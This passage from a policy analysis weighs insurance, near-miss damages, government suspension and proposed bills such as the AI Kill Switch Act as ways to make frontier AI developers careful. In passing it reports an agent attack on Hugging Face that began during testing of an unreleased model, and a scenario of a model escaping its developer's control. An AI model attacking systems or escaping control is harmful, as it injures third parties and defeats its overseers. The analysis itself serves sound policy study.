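But insurance did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Afterwards, plant owners created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants, and a mutual insurer that covers only the institute's members. Since 1975 the law had required all operators to share the cost of a major accident, but only after it happened, and this had not led them to set up anything similar. The institute also relied on the federal regulator, which could revoke a plant's licence. The institute once got two senior executives dismissed by leaking damaging information to the regulator. The nuclear experience therefore supports using insurance alongside a strong regulator, not in place of one.

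An AI developer's insurer could act before it had to pay a claim, by inspecting the developer, raising the premium or refusing cover. If the annual premium were 10 percent of the amount insured, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, and doubling that would hardly deter a developer that could gain $20 billion by rushing. Refusing cover would deter it if the law barred uninsured developers from operating and the government enforced that law. But a mutual insurer owned by a few competing developers might be reluctant to refuse one of its owners, or too eager to exclude a rival.

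Insurers have also misjudged rare disasters. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. Afterwards, Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Life insurers had planned for a pandemic and coped fairly well with COVID-19, but business-interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily. Trout concludes that insurers price a danger reasonably well once they have thought of it. That may be harder with AI, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old, whereas an insurer can study the same nuclear reactor for decades.

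### Damages for near misses

A court can't collect damages from a developer that a catastrophe has bankrupted. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, has published a proposal to make developers pay for the risk of such a catastrophe when a smaller accident happens. If a model did limited harm that could easily have been catastrophic, the developer would pay for the harm plus punitive damages, an extra amount meant to deter.

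Suppose releasing a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would do $1 trillion more harm than the developer could pay for, and a 1 in 100 chance of a related near miss. The expected unpaid harm is $100 million. If a court charges an extra $10 billion for a near miss, the expected charge is also $100 million, so the developer has the right incentive even though it could not pay for the disaster in full.

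If the chance of a near miss were only 1 in 5,000, the court would have to charge $500 billion, which might bankrupt the developer. If no near miss came before the disaster, this method would not work at all. An article from the Institute for Law & AI acknowledges this limit. It also notes that one developer's progress can push its rivals to hurry, and that liability law can't sensibly make that developer pay for the harm its rivals then cause.

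The court would have to decide how easily a near miss could have become a catastrophe. For the attack on Hugging Face, it would have to estimate how often similar agents would do enormous harm. If its estimate were ten times too low, the damages would be too. A developer might also learn to prevent or hide small incidents without making a disaster less likely, so the damages should depend on how closely small incidents are linked to disasters.

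This threat might be easier to carry out than closure, because a victim could sue without the executive branch's approval and OpenAI could lose $10 billion and keep operating. But under current US law, victims must prove negligence and courts can award punitive damages only in limited circumstances, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Courts could change some of this themselves, but a developer won't become more careful because of a penalty it doesn't expect. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that legislation would be needed to announce the new penalties credibly before the first case.

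### Permission that a government can withdraw

A bank needs a charter to operate, and an AI developer could need permission to train or sell its most capable models. Even without such a requirement, in June 2026 the US government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. It had banned the company from the Pentagon in February.

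A three-week delay to all of Anthropic's profits would cost about 0.6 percent of its franchise value, and a suspension of only some models should cost less. The episode shows that the government will interrupt a major developer's business, but not that it would close one. The threat of suspension gives developers a reason to be careful only if they think carelessness makes a suspension more likely. If they think suspensions depend on their relations with the president, the threat lowers V without rewarding safety.

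Two proposals would set clearer rules:

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident outside structured testing | An imminent danger of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion |
| Who reports it | The developer, within 15 days | Independent evaluators, within 72 hours |
| Who could stop the model | The Department of Homeland Security | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

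Two members of Congress introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. But the attack began during a test of an unreleased model, and the bill doesn't cover structured tests or systems that developers don't offer to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A developer that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20 million a day. If it stood to gain $500 million by continuing, the maximum penalty would take 25 days to equal that gain.

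Anthropic's draft would let a judge act before any harm occurred, but only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed so far has done damage on the scale the draft covers. To act early, a judge would therefore have to accept a prediction of unprecedented harm. Developers could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on what the evaluators found.

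The draft would also protect Anthropic by requiring federal agencies to go to a judge before suspending a model. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill.

The more government departments and businesses depend on a developer, the more a shutdown would hurt them too. A government might be more willing to ban the developer from releasing its next model, since they could keep using the current ones. The ban could still cost the developer a lot, because customers move to newer models quickly.

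### Who would pay for the extra caution

A $200 million insurance premium is about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate, but twice the revenue of a startup that takes in $100 million a year. Trout suggests that smaller developers could buy less cover. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil would instead make the required insurance rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A small company with a dangerous model could then still face a large bill. Weil's approach protects the public better, but it may leave the market to companies that are already rich.

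Rules that protect developers' profits would take a lot of money from users and make developers hardly any more cautious. With a discount factor of 0.9, a developer needs another $100 billion of profit a year, paid by users, to make its franchise worth $1,000 billion more. If f is 0.5 percent, this puts another $5 billion at stake. When rushing adds a 1 percent risk of serious harm, the developer's expected loss rises by $50 million.

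Raising f, the share of its value a developer would lose if it caused harm, from 0.5 to 5 percent would put another $45 billion at stake for a developer worth $1,000 billion. Its profits would not have to rise first. If causing harm costs a developer almost nothing, a government should make the penalty credible before it considers protecting the developer's franchise value.

### What is law in December 2026

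| Status | Measures |
|---|---|
| Law | EU powers to fine developers and restrict access to the European market; California's rules on safety plans and incident reports, with New York's to follow on 1 January; ordinary liability for negligence |
| Voluntary | Developers' own pauses, promises to admit outside evaluators and other industry pledges |
| Bills in Congress | The AI Kill Switch Act; the FRONTIER Act, which covers audits and incident reporting |
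| Drafts and other proposals | Anthropic's bill, compulsory catastrophe insurance, damages for near misses, surety bonds for AI developers and a supervised industry body |

In September, US senators were discussing a "duty of care" that would make developers design their models to prevent catastrophes. Under the proposal, the government could have blocked unsafe models, and developers could have challenged its decisions in court (CNA, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). President Trump suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI (Reuters, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). By the end of the month, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October, a House Democrat circulated a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed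 by AI to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Senate Democrats have promised comprehensive AI legislation, and Republican senator Ted Cruz hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risks, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain while Trump remains president. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may move faster. Anthropic's draft and the original FRONTIER Act would both override some state laws, though one of the Act's sponsors now wants to let states keep stricter rules.
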